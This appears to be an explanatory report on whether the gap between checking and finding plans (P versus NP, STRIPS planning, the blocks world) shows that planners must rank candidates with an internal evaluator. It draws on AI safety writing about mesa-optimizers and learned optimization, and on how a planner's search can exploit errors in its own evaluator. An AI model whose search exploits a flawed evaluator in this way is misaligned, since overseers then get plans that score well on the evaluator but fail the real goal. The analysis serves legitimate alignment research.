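# Does the gap between checking a plan and finding one show that planners must rank candidate plans?

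## The argument and the terms it uses

Planning means working out a course of action that will achieve a goal. For many goals, checking a proposed plan takes far less work than finding one. The best-known formal statement of this gap is the conjecture P ≠ NP, a central open problem in computer science. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from the gap that any system that can make plans for problems that are new to it must propose possible plans, evaluate them and keep the best, and so must contain an internal evaluator. This inference takes several steps, and each needs its own support.

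A dispatcher has to plan a route for a van with 20 parcels. Each customer has named a time window, the driver has to be back at the depot by six, and a table gives the driving time between any two addresses. If someone hands her an order of stops, she can add up the driving times and compare each arrival with its window. After 21 comparisons, including the return to the depot, she knows whether the schedule works. If nobody hands her an order, she has to find one. Twenty stops allow about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 77 years to try them all. With 25 stops, checking one order takes five more comparisons, but trying every order would take roughly 490 million years. Routing programs use shortcuts instead, some of them very good, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every such problem as the number of stops grows.

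In this report, a *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, meant to bring about a goal. A *planner* is any system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan, such as the dispatcher or a routing program. A *candidate plan* is a complete plan that the planner is considering but has not adopted. An unfinished plan is a *partial plan*. A *checker* accepts or rejects a plan. An *evaluator* gives a plan a score, such as total hours on the road, so that plans can be compared.

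If the dispatcher writes down complete orders of stops and checks each until one meets every time window, she is using *generate-and-test*. If she finds three orders that work, adds up the hours for each and takes the shortest, she is *ranking*. If all the customers lived along a single road and there were no time windows, she would send the driver down the road, stopping at each house in turn, because their layout determines the order. This is *direct construction*, which means computing a plan from the problem without checking or comparing complete candidates.

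### Polynomial time, P and NP

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, n, which could be the number of stops, for instance. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every possibility usually takes exponential time, which grows like 2^n or faster. At n = 100, n³ is one million and 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30.

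An algorithm whose running time grows as a fixed power of the input size can still be too slow to be practical, as one that took n^1000 steps would be. According to an essay in the journal *Inference*, the complexity theorist Avi Wigderson counts even that as a leap, because whoever replaces an exponential search with a polynomial algorithm must have had a fundamental idea about the problem. The essay compares exponential search to looking for a needle in a haystack by inspecting every stalk, and a polynomial algorithm to using a magnet.

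P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a checker can verify in polynomial time. The question "Is there an order of stops that meets every window?" belongs to NP because a working order is itself the proof. The definition doesn't require short proofs for no answers, so if no order works, there may be no short way to prove it.

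The standard example of an NP problem is *satisfiability*. The input is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one, about which of three parcels A, B and C go out today:

- A or B goes.
- A stays, or C goes.
- B stays, or C stays.
- A or C goes.

Three parcels give eight possible loadings, and one can check a loading by reading down the four lines. Only loading A and C and leaving B behind satisfies them all. One can find this loading by going through the eight, or by reasoning from the lines without writing down and testing any complete loading. If A stays, the first line requires B to go and the fourth requires C to go, but the third rules out sending both. So A must go, which means that C must go too, by the second line, and B must stay, by the third.

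The example is easy because each line mentions only two parcels, and a polynomial-time method can solve formulas of that shape by following such chains of consequences. If lines can have three variables, no known method is fast on every formula. A formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 possible assignments, but a checker can test any one of them in a single pass through the formula.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would yield, by an efficient translation, a polynomial-time algorithm for every other problem in NP. A problem in NP with this property is *NP-complete*. A year after Cook's paper Richard Karp published a list of 21 such problems from across mathematics, and researchers have since identified thousands, in fields from biology to economics. The delivery problem is also NP-complete. Without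 the customers' windows, but with the driver's deadline, it is the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem.

Every problem in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, meaning that their solutions can be checked quickly but not found quickly. If it is true, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe it, but after half a century nobody has proved it.

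Restricting the definition to yes-or-no questions loses little. Anyone who could quickly decide whether a formula is satisfiable could also quickly find a satisfying assignment. They would set the first variable to true, check whether the formula can still be satisfied, switch the variable to false if not, and repeat this for each remaining variable.

### The argument in five steps

Put as strongly as possible, the inference from checking to ranking runs as follows.

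1. For new problems, checking a plan costs far less than finding one.
2. Because finding is hard, no direct method leads from the problem to a plan.
3. The planner cannot look the plan up, because there are too many possible problems and too many possible plans.
4. So the planner must propose candidate plans and test them.
5. Testing several candidates and keeping the best is ranking, so every capable planner contains an evaluator.

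The list is a reconstruction. A literature search found no author who asserts all five steps, and the writers below are committed only to the steps they state.

Step 1 has the most support. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists Sudoku, the code behind a large website and questions that take hundreds of web pages to answer as tasks far easier to verify than to solve. But he notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and that a diet someone invents in a sentence may take years to test. Wei uses the asymmetry to argue for a different conclusion, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. This claim is about training and does not cover how the trained system works afterwards.

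His explanation of the Sudoku case does come close to step 4, since he says the puzzle is hard because the solver has to try many candidates. But a person solving an easy newspaper grid mostly fills in digits that the rules force, much as in the parcel example.

In AI safety, the usual slogan for step 1 is that verification is easier than generation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth attributes it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is somewhat stronger than the slogan. Wentworth rejects the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*.

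Step 2 rarely appears as a separate claim, even though it is where the argument moves from how hard it is to find a plan to how a planner finds one. The forum post *three questions about mesa optimizers* comes close to stating it for a single task, in which a neural network receives a polynomial f(x) and must output the x between 0 and 1 at which f is largest. The post's author thinks the network might try many values and keep the best, or might take the derivative and apply Newton's method, which finds a root by repeated approximation. The author cannot imagine the network doing the task well without some sort of search or optimization.

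A solver can maximise some polynomials over an interval without comparing the heights of two candidates. If f(x) = ax² + bx + c and the curve opens downwards, the maximum is at −b/2a, or at the nearer end of the interval if that point falls outside it. With a higher degree, the solver may have to compare the heights at the turning points and the two ends of the interval. A polynomial of degree d has at most d − 1 turning points, so there are at most d + 1 candidates. Whether step 2 holds can therefore change within one family of problems, depending on what the solver knows about it.

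*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) gives the fullest statement of step 3 and much of step 4. Gillen and Barnett consider AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. In such tasks, only a tiny share of the possible action sequences succeeds, nobody can specify the right sequence in advance, and the obstacles are new and varied. An AI cannot have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, since there could be arbitrarily many, so it must calculate strategies as obstacles arise. They add that computing every strategy beforehand would take an enormous amount of work, most of it on obstacles that never turn up.

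Five years earlier, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had presented a small mathematical model of that trade-off. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. If training produced the optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the paper also published as a forum post, discusses when training will produce one.

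They measure effort in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of possible policies, a policy being a rule for how to act. Say that training can spend B bits in total and that the environment contains N instances, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Giving the learned system the ability to apply x bits of its own to whatever instance it meets costs training f(x) bits. The rest of the training effort has to be spread over all N instances, so the total effort that reaches each one is

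(B − f(x)) / N + x.

As an invented example, let B be 1,000, and let a run-time ability worth 10 bits per instance use up 400 of it. With 10 instances, training that uses all of B on ready-made responses gives each instance 100 bits, while training that also develops the run-time ability gives each 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 instances, each instance gets 10 bits under the first approach and 16 under the second. The two approaches are equal at 40 instances, and beyond that the advantage of the run-time ability grows with the number of instances.

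Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. An important one here is the assumption that tomorrow's deliveries need a policy with nothing in common with today's, which is false. The bits also measure how far the options are narrowed, whether or not any are scored. The reasoning about parcels A, B and C cut eight loadings down to one, which is three halvings, or three bits, without scoring any of them. The model gives a reason to expect computation at run time instead of memorised answers, but it does not settle whether that computation consists of comparing plans, as step 4 requires.

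On step 4, Gillen and Barnett write that a robustly capable AI needs "some means of recognizing actions that lead to success". That amounts to a checker of some sort, though it could work on single moves or partial plans without ever evaluating a complete candidate. Hubinger and colleagues argue from board games. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a system trained on it has no need to search. For chess and Go, the best programs of 2019 relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations from the present position and concentrates on those that turn out well. They thought a network trained to play chess well without that built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it internally. They qualify their claim with "plausibly" and "arguably", which makes it weaker than the "must" in step 4.

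Nobody disputes that many planners work this way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle, describes traditional online planning algorithms as using a model of what each action leads to so that they can explore many courses of action. With more computing time, these algorithms can evaluate more plans and make better decisions.

Step 5 appears in the literature mostly through definitions. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers because such algorithms search through possible plans and pick those that do well on some objective. If that is what "planning algorithm" means, step 5 is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about a system that returns good plans in some other way. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions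 from a start state to a goal state, and search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. These definitions leave open whether everything that produces plans does so by search.

Gillen and Barnett conclude that a powerful AI will *behave* roughly as if it chose actions for their outcomes, but they don't go as far as step 5. They commit to very little about the AI's internal machinery, which they expect to be a mess.

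### Checking, ranking and maximising

"The planner contains an evaluator" can mean more than one thing, and the argument looks better or worse depending on the reading.

On the weakest reading, the planner *checks some plans*. At some point it tests a complete candidate plan, and the plan can fail the test. A dispatcher does this when she reads through one order of stops before giving it to the driver, and she needs only a checker to do it.

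A stronger conclusion is that the planner *ranks several plans*. This requires an evaluator to score at least two candidates, so that the planner can prefer the one with the higher score. For example, a person might compare the hours for three orders.

The strongest conclusion is that the planner *maximises a score over all plans*. If v(p) is the score of plan p, the planner returns a plan p* such that v(p*) ≥ v(p) for every possible plan p. For the van, it returns an order that scores at least as high as each of the 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

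None of these implies the next. Generate-and-test stops at the first candidate that passes, so it checks without ranking. A checker can be written as an evaluator with two scores, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, but a planner that stops at its first 1 still hasn't compared any candidates with each other. The definition of NP supplies only a checker, so a score that separates good plans from better ones has to come from somewhere else.

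Ranking a few candidates usually falls far short of maximising, since the best of three orders is seldom the best of all possible orders. Ranking can find the true maximum when mathematics rules out anything better, as in the polynomial task, where calculus guarantees that no point is higher than the best of the d + 1 points compared. The dispatcher has no such guarantee, so an order she left out may be better than any she compared.

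All three conclusions concern what happens inside the planner. Behaviour alone cannot establish them, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any optimization. The cap perfectly maximises an objective that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, but we learn nothing about the cap by describing it this way. For "every planner ranks plans" to be worth arguing about, it must mean that every planner contains a computation that scores candidates and uses the scores to choose.

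The question came up because an evaluator can be wrong, and search tends to find its errors. Suppose a typing error in the table of driving times lists a 40-minute cross-town trip as 4 minutes. An order of stops picked at random will probably not include that trip, but one picked for having the lowest total in the table very likely will. The more orders the dispatcher compares, the more likely she is to choose one whose total is low because of the mistake. The same worry arises in AI safety, where the stakes are higher. If every capable planner ranks plans by an internal evaluator, then each planner's own search may exploit its evaluator's errors, and making planners safe would seem to require evaluators with no errors that a powerful search could find.

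How much of this follows depends on which of the three conclusions is true. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, uses "grader-optimization" to mean choosing plans in order to maximize an evaluator's output. He does not count picking the most enjoyable of five plans as grader-optimization.

### New instances and new kinds of problem

The phrase "new problems" in step 1 covers two different situations. Tomorrow's 20 addresses are a *new instance* of a kind of problem the dispatcher handles every day. Organising the evacuation of a flooded district would be a *new kind of problem* for her.

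A planner can handle new instances without memorising answers or ranking plans each time. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to evolve generalized planners. Each is a Python program that has to produce plans for many instances of one planning domain, meaning one type of problem with fixed rules. Their system keeps improving the programs to make the plans shorter. They tested it on six existing benchmark domains and two new ones.

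That process involves a lot of scoring, but the scoring happens during design and compares programs, not plans. A finished program that receives a new instance may compare plans, or it may follow a recipe that works throughout the domain. Either way, it can handle instances that nobody listed in advance, so a planner's ability to handle new instances does not show that it ranks plans while solving them.

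New kinds of problem are harder to handle with strategies prepared in advance, and Gillen and Barnett use them in their argument. They argue that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles of one class can probably overcome another of roughly the same class. If an entirely new class of obstacle appears, they say, the prepared strategies will not generalise well to it, but a system that stores the desired outcome can try to understand the obstacle and compute a new strategy. This is a better case for run-time computation than the large number of delivery schedules, because no one has yet written a recipe for the new class of obstacle.

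The line between a new instance and a new kind is not sharp. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. It is unclear whether an environment that keeps its broad features fixed and varies all the details should count as more diverse than one with two families of instances, similar within each family and different between them. A delivery round with a closed bridge is a new instance for a program that accepts any table of driving times, but it may be something quite new for a driver who has memorised one route.

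P and NP concern only new instances of a known kind of problem. Satisfiability, for example, is one kind of problem with infinitely many instances, and the same checker works for all of them. If P ≠ NP, no single polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance. The conjecture does not apply to a planner that meets a new kind of problem and does not yet know what a correct answer would look like. The dispatcher with the flooded district has to decide what counts as a good evacuation before she can check a plan for one, and complexity theory does not guarantee that checking is fast for that part of her work.

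## Formal planning problems: how hard it is to check a plan and to find one

Research on automated planning offers the clearest test of step 1, the premise that checking a plan takes far less work than finding one. Planning researchers define a problem in full before anyone tries to solve it, so nobody has to judge what counts as success, and theorists can prove how much work checking and finding take. Their results support step 1 for some kinds of planning problem and go against it for others.

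### Checking a plan for three blocks

The usual notation for planning problems is *STRIPS*, named after an early planning program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. A STRIPS problem has a list of *facts*, each of which is true or false at any moment. Every *action* has *preconditions*, which are the facts that must be true or false before the action can work, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The problem also gives the facts that are true at the start, and a goal. A *state* assigns true or false to every fact, so n facts allow 2^n states.

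A favourite example is the *blocks world*, which has cubical blocks and a table with room for all of them. The only kind of action is to move a block with nothing on top of it onto the table or another such block. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, writes out a small case that planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The case uses 12 facts, three about whether a block is clear, meaning that nothing is on it, and nine about what a block is resting on. There are 18 possible moves.

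Suppose someone proposes this plan:

| Move | What it requires | What it makes false | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | C is clear; C is on A | C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear |
| B from the table to C | B is clear; B is on the table; C is clear | B is on the table; C is clear | B is on C |
| A from the table to B | A is clear; A is on the table; B is clear | A is on the table; B is clear | A is on B |

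At the start, C is clear and on A, so C can move to the table, which leaves A clear. B and C are both clear and B is on the table, so B can move onto C. Then A and B are clear and A is on the table, so A can move onto B. Now A is on B and B is on C, as the goal requires, so the plan passes. Swapping the last two moves makes the check fail at the move of B onto C, because A is already on B and B is no longer clear.

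Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) use this check to define a valid plan in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. They prove that transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn it for long plans in some classes of domain but not in all. Under Bylander's more lenient rule, an action whose preconditions fail has no effect, and only the final state counts. With either rule, checking a plan of L actions in a problem with n facts takes at most about L × n steps.

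### Finding a plan of any length

Bylander proves that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can check every possible short proof in turn, reusing the same memory. Every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into any PSPACE-complete problem, so a polynomial-time planner for STRIPS would yield polynomial-time methods for all of PSPACE, including NP. Few researchers expect such methods to exist, but nobody has proved that they don't.

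Polynomial memory is enough to determine whether a plan exists. With n facts, there are at most 2^n states. Any loop that returns to an earlier state can be cut from a plan, so a solvable problem has a plan of fewer than 2^n steps. To check whether at most N steps can lead from state S to state T, a computer can try each state M as a halfway point and check whether N/2 steps are enough to get from S to M, and again from M to T. It checks each half the same way until it reaches single actions. Starting from 2^n steps, this takes n halvings, and the computer stores only a few states at each level, so the memory grows roughly as n². The running time grows roughly as 2^(n²), which makes the method impractical.

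Bylander shows that no problem in PSPACE is harder than deciding whether a plan exists by turning an arbitrary computation into a planning problem. He takes a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and gives it a tape of polynomial length. The facts in the planning problem record the symbol in each square, the machine's position on the tape and its internal state. Three actions carry out one step of the machine, each with at most two preconditions and two effects. The goal is a fact that can become true only if the machine accepts its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts.

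In their lecture course *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger (2025) give a version of this proof in which the machine is deterministic, so at most one action is possible in any state. A planner can follow the forced moves and see whether they reach the goal, which may take exponentially many steps. These problems are as hard as any in PSPACE, yet each has at most one plan, apart from versions padded with useless actions. So a problem can be hard without having many candidate plans, whereas the argument for ranking depends on the difficulty coming from the number of candidates.

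Bylander adds that his results do not depend on the planner's design and apply equally to planners that deliberate, react or reuse old cases.

### When plans are short

If every solvable problem of some kind has a plan of polynomial length, then deciding whether a plan exists is in NP, because the plan serves as a short proof. Plans stay this short under a restriction Bylander describes, in which no action can make a fact false. Facts that become true then stay true, and a planner can leave out any action that adds no new fact, so a problem with n facts never needs more than n actions.

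Planning under this restriction is still NP-complete. Bylander proves this by rewriting satisfiability as a planning problem, and the puzzle about parcels A, B and C shows how. Each parcel gets two facts, "goes" and "stays", and each of the four lines gets one fact, "holds". All ten facts are false at the start. One action makes "A goes" true, but only if "A stays" is false. Another makes "A stays" true, but only if "A goes" is false. B and C have the same pair of actions, so the planner has to commit to one or the other for each parcel. If "A goes" is true, another action can make "line 1 holds" true, because line 1 requires A or B to go. The goal is to make all four lines hold.

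A plan for this problem consists of seven actions, three to settle the parcels and four to tick off the lines. Checking the plan takes seven short steps, but finding it requires solving the puzzle. The same translation works for a formula with 1,000 variables. Step 1 is strongest here because, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time planner can solve every problem of this kind, while a checker needs only a single pass through the plan.

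### When plans are exponentially long

The Tower of Hanoi gives a different result. A pile of n discs, all of different sizes, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to end up on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

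T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1.

The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves to solve. Three discs take 7 moves, 20 discs take 1,048,575 and 40 discs take about 1.1 trillion. A STRIPS description of the puzzle with 40 discs needs fewer than 1,000 facts.

A checker has to go through all 1.1 trillion moves, so checking the plan takes as long as writing it out. Finding it takes no longer, because the reasoning that gives the minimum also gives a recipe, which is to move n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and move the n − 1 discs on top of it. Following the recipe produces each move in turn without any failed attempts. Step 1 is false for this puzzle, because checking and finding both take about 2^n steps.

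Whether checking looks fast also depends on how one measures it. Checking a STRIPS plan is always quick relative to the length of the plan, but it can take exponential time relative to the size of the problem. In the extreme case, a shortest plan passes through a large share of the 2^n states. A computer could then find the plan by visiting every state once and trying every action there, which would take longer than checking only by a factor of about the number of actions.

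Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, show that a blocks world can contain the Tower of Hanoi if blocks vary in size, no block can be put on a smaller one, and the table can hold only a limited number of blocks. They do not conclude that planning in this world lies outside NP. A short proof that a plan of some length exists might not require writing out the plan. For the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the formula 2^n − 1 gives the plan's length.

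Even with very simple actions, it can be hard to know whether plans stay short. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, study problems in which each action has one precondition and one effect. Nobody knows whether plan existence for these problems belongs to NP. The researchers used a satisfiability solver to show that the shortest plan never exceeds 29 actions for problems with five facts, or 39 for problems with six. The result for six facts took about two weeks on one processor core. For seven facts, they found a problem whose shortest plan has 50 actions, but could not rule out problems that need more.

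### Any plan or a shortest plan

In the ordinary blocks world, with blocks of equal size and a large table, finding a plan is easy. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so m blocks take at most 2m moves. Gupta and Nau show that the time needed to produce this plan grows linearly with the size of the problem. Checking the plan takes about as long, so for someone who will accept any valid plan, step 1 fails here too.

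Such a plan can be wasteful. Suppose ten blocks form a tower, and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the other nine still stacked in order. Unstacking every block and rebuilding the tower of nine takes 17 moves, but moving the top block to the table achieves the goal in one.

A small change to the method limits the waste. We can assume that the goal says where every block belongs, because Gupta and Nau show how to complete a vaguer goal without making the shortest plan any longer. A block is *settled* if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal puts them. Suppose q of the m blocks are settled.

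- Every unsettled block has to move at least once. Either it rests on the wrong thing or some block beneath it does, and nobody can pull a block out from under others. So every plan has at least m − q moves.
- Settled blocks never have unsettled ones beneath them. The planner can therefore lift each unsettled block onto the table without touching a settled one, and then put each in its final place, working upwards. That takes at most 2(m − q) moves.

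The plan is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest one. Gupta and Nau's algorithm has the same guarantee and usually saves more moves, because it moves a block directly to its final place whenever it can. On the Sussman anomaly, it puts C on the table, B on C and A on B, which is the shortest plan. It extends a partial plan one move at a time and never constructs a second complete plan. Slaney and Thiebaux later showed, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, that such methods can run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs solved problems with ten thousand blocks in a second, and the plans averaged well under twice the minimum length.

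Finding the *shortest* plan is much harder. Gupta and Nau prove that it is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. They had asked several prominent planning researchers a version of the question in conversation, and some thought the problem was obviously easy while others thought it was obviously difficult.

The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call *deadlocks*. Suppose A stands on C and B stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. A cannot go to D until B is moved, and B cannot go to C until A is moved. One of them must be moved to the table first, so the plan takes three moves, one more than the number of unsettled blocks. With a single deadlock, it makes no difference which block goes to the table. But deadlocks can overlap, and moving one block to the table may resolve several at once. In one of Gupta and Nau's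 examples, moving a certain block to the table resolves three deadlocks, more than any other move. Every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, but one plan without it takes 15.

Their simple algorithm always finds a shortest plan if the problem has no deadlocks. When there are many deadlocks, choosing the fewest blocks to set aside amounts to a known NP-complete problem, which is to remove the fewest arrows from a network so that no route along the remaining arrows returns to its start.

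The yes-or-no version, deciding whether a plan of L moves or fewer exists, is NP-complete. Checking a plan only requires stepping through it and counting its moves. So in the same blocks world, step 1 fails for a planner that can use any plan but holds, if P ≠ NP, for one that must stay within a tight move limit.

### Benchmark domains

Other planning domains resemble the blocks world in this respect. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) examines how hard it is to find any plan, and how hard it is to find a shortest one, in the domains that the third and fourth International Planning Competitions used to test planning programs.

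Five of them, with tasks such as moving crates between depots and scheduling satellite observations, are like the blocks world in that a planner can quickly find a plan by handling one subgoal at a time, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. In two other domains, finding any plan at all is NP-hard. One is a generalised form of the card game FreeCell, and the other involves moving different oil products through the same pipelines when some products must not touch. *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, by Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, also classifies domains from the first four competitions by how close a fast method can get to the shortest plan.

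The Airport domain is harder still. Aircraft must taxi to their destinations without coming too close to each other. The competition took some instances from real data for Munich Airport, but the domain's rules also allow much harder layouts, and Helmert proves that planning for the full range of allowed layouts is PSPACE-complete. For some layouts the shortest plan is exponentially long, so any planner needs exponential time just to write a plan down. He also reports a proof that the domain stays PSPACE-complete even if no state allows more than one action.

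A domain about restoring electricity after a fault is at the other end. Helmert shows how to find a *shortest* plan for it in polynomial time. The planner waits for the circuit breakers that feed faulty lines to open. It then opens every switch that connects a faulty line to one that can safely have power, which any successful plan must do at some point. After that, no remaining switch can send power into a fault. The planner closes these remaining switches one at a time, each time choosing one that brings power to at least one more line. If k separate sections of the network are without power, any plan must close at least k switches, and this one closes exactly k.

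The procedure never compares two plans, yet its result is optimal. Helmert notes that the domain had proved very challenging for the best planning programs of the time. Those programs were general-purpose and did not have his procedure. If a planner can check a plan much more easily than it can find one, it may be because the planner lacks an existing method.

### When checking is hard as well

In all the checks so far, the starting state was known and every action had a predictable result. Without those conditions, even a short plan can be hard to check.

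**Every possible start.** Suppose that any of the parcels A, B and C may already be in the van and the planner cannot see which are, so there are eight possible starts. The planner has four actions, one for each line of the puzzle, and each sets off an alarm if the loading breaks its line. The action for "A or B goes" sets off the alarm only if A and B have both stayed behind. The plan is to take all four actions, and the goal is to set off the alarm. Under Bylander's rule, an action whose preconditions fail does nothing, so the plan can run from any start.

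This plan succeeds from seven of the eight starts. It fails if A and C are on the van and B is not, because this loading satisfies every line. A plan of this form works from every start exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula. Checking such a plan is therefore as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, which is *coNP-complete*. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose *no* answers have short proofs. A single bad start proves that a plan can fail, but k unknown facts give 2^k starts, and no known method always gives a short proof that a plan succeeds from all of them.

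Finding such plans is still harder than checking them, even though checking is no longer easy. Helmert and Röger list deciding whether a plan exists as EXPSPACE-complete if the actions can also have more than one result and the planner observes nothing along the way. Problems in EXPSPACE may need exponential memory, and some provably lie outside PSPACE.

**Chance outcomes.** If a fair coin decides whether each parcel is on the van, the same plan succeeds with probability 7/8. To calculate such a probability exactly, a checker has to count the choices of values that satisfy the formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any do. If the lines of the formula can be any length, even deciding whether a plan succeeds more often than it fails is complete for the class PP, which contains both NP and coNP. Finding a good enough plan is no easier in general, because even when only one plan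 is possible, the planner has to work out whether it is good enough.

Estimating the plan's probability of success takes much less computation. If a checker simulates the plan 10,000 times, the estimate has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however many parcels there are. Step 1 therefore still largely holds if a small error is acceptable. Sampling is little help to a checker that has to tell 50% from a probability very slightly above 50%.

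In **hierarchical planning**, the problem includes rules for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and a plan is valid only if it results from following those rules. Suppose the dispatcher may assign stops only in ready-made rounds, each used whole or not at all, but the driver may mix the stops of different rounds in any order. To produce a permitted list, the dispatcher picks some rounds and writes down their stops.

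An auditor who sees only the finished list has to work out whether some set of whole rounds accounts for every stop exactly once. This problem, *exact cover*, is one of the 21 on Karp's list of NP-complete problems. Here checking a plan is harder than finding one, the reverse of step 1, because the dispatcher knows which rounds she chose and the auditor doesn't. If she writes the round beside each stop, checking becomes easy again. Finding a plan is not always this easy. For hierarchical planning in its most general form, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

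**The claim that a plan is optimal.** The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* describes someone with eight errands and a route that takes three hours of driving, and asks whether a better route exists. A computer can quickly try all 40,320 orders of eight errands, but the question becomes hard to answer with many more stops. Finding a shorter route would prove that the first one could be improved, but if the first is already the best, there may be no short way to prove it.

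The same asymmetry holds in the blocks world. Confirming that a 15-move plan is the shortest requires proving that no plan of 14 or fewer moves exists. Deciding whether there is a plan of L moves or fewer is NP-complete, so deciding whether every plan takes more than L moves is coNP-complete. Some cases are easy. The Sussman anomaly has three unsettled blocks, so no plan can be shorter than its three-move plan. When deadlocks overlap, counting unsettled blocks is no longer enough to prove that a plan is the shortest. For general STRIPS problems, Helmert and Röger show that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is PSPACE-complete. Deciding that no such plan exists is equally hard, because the same computation answers both questions.

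Comparing two plans by length only requires counting their steps, so a planner can easily rank the plans it has already found. Verifying that a plan is at least as good as all the others is harder, and a planner would have to do this to confirm that it had maximised its score.

| Problem | Cost of checking | Cost of finding | Does step 1 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, any valid plan | Proportional to the plan's length | Proportional to the problem's size | No, both are fast |
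| Blocks world, a plan of at most L moves | Polynomial | NP-complete | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| Blocks world, a shortest plan, with proof that it is shortest | coNP-complete for the claim that every plan takes more than L moves | NP-hard | No, both are hard |
| STRIPS with plans of polynomial length | Polynomial | NP-complete | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| STRIPS with no limit on length | Polynomial in the plan's length, which may be exponential | PSPACE-complete | Only where plans are short enough to check quickly |
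| Tower of Hanoi | About 2^n steps | About 2^n steps, using the recipe | No, the costs are equal |
| A plan that must work from every possible start | coNP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete if actions can also vary in their results | Finding costs more, but checking is not cheap |
| A plan with chance outcomes | PP-complete for "more likely to succeed than fail"; cheap to estimate | At least as hard as checking | For estimates, largely; for exact answers, checking is not cheap |
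| A hierarchical plan without its breakdown into tasks | NP-complete in the example of the rounds | Easy in that example; undecidable in general | No in the example, where checking is harder |

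## Plans that can be judged but not proved correct

A short program can tell whether a blocks-world plan is valid. Most plans that people care about have no such test. Nobody can prove from a plan to open a clinic that the clinic will succeed, although experienced people can judge whether the plan looks sound. Step 1 can support a conclusion about all capable planners only if checking takes less work than finding for plans like this too.

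### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the idea that checking is easier than finding appeals to people because of a selection effect. People who think a lot about P and NP see many problems where it holds, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The idea then amounts to saying that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which he calls a less impressive claim.

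His counterexample is about computer programs. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no algorithm can take any program at all and decide whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops for ever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". Either way, H's output is wrong. The newsletter Computer Things explains a more general result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect test for any non-trivial property of what programs do. It adds that tests can still exist for particular kinds of program and input.

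One commenter on Wentworth's post compared the example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone can pour a 12-inch pile and be sure it is tall enough, but judging another person's pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments. A check can still be useful without settling every case, because a customer can respond to a borderline pile by asking for a taller one, or to a baffling program by asking for another. Another commenter suggested accepting only programs without loops or recursion. This check is quick and never passes a program that runs for ever, though it rejects many that would halt.

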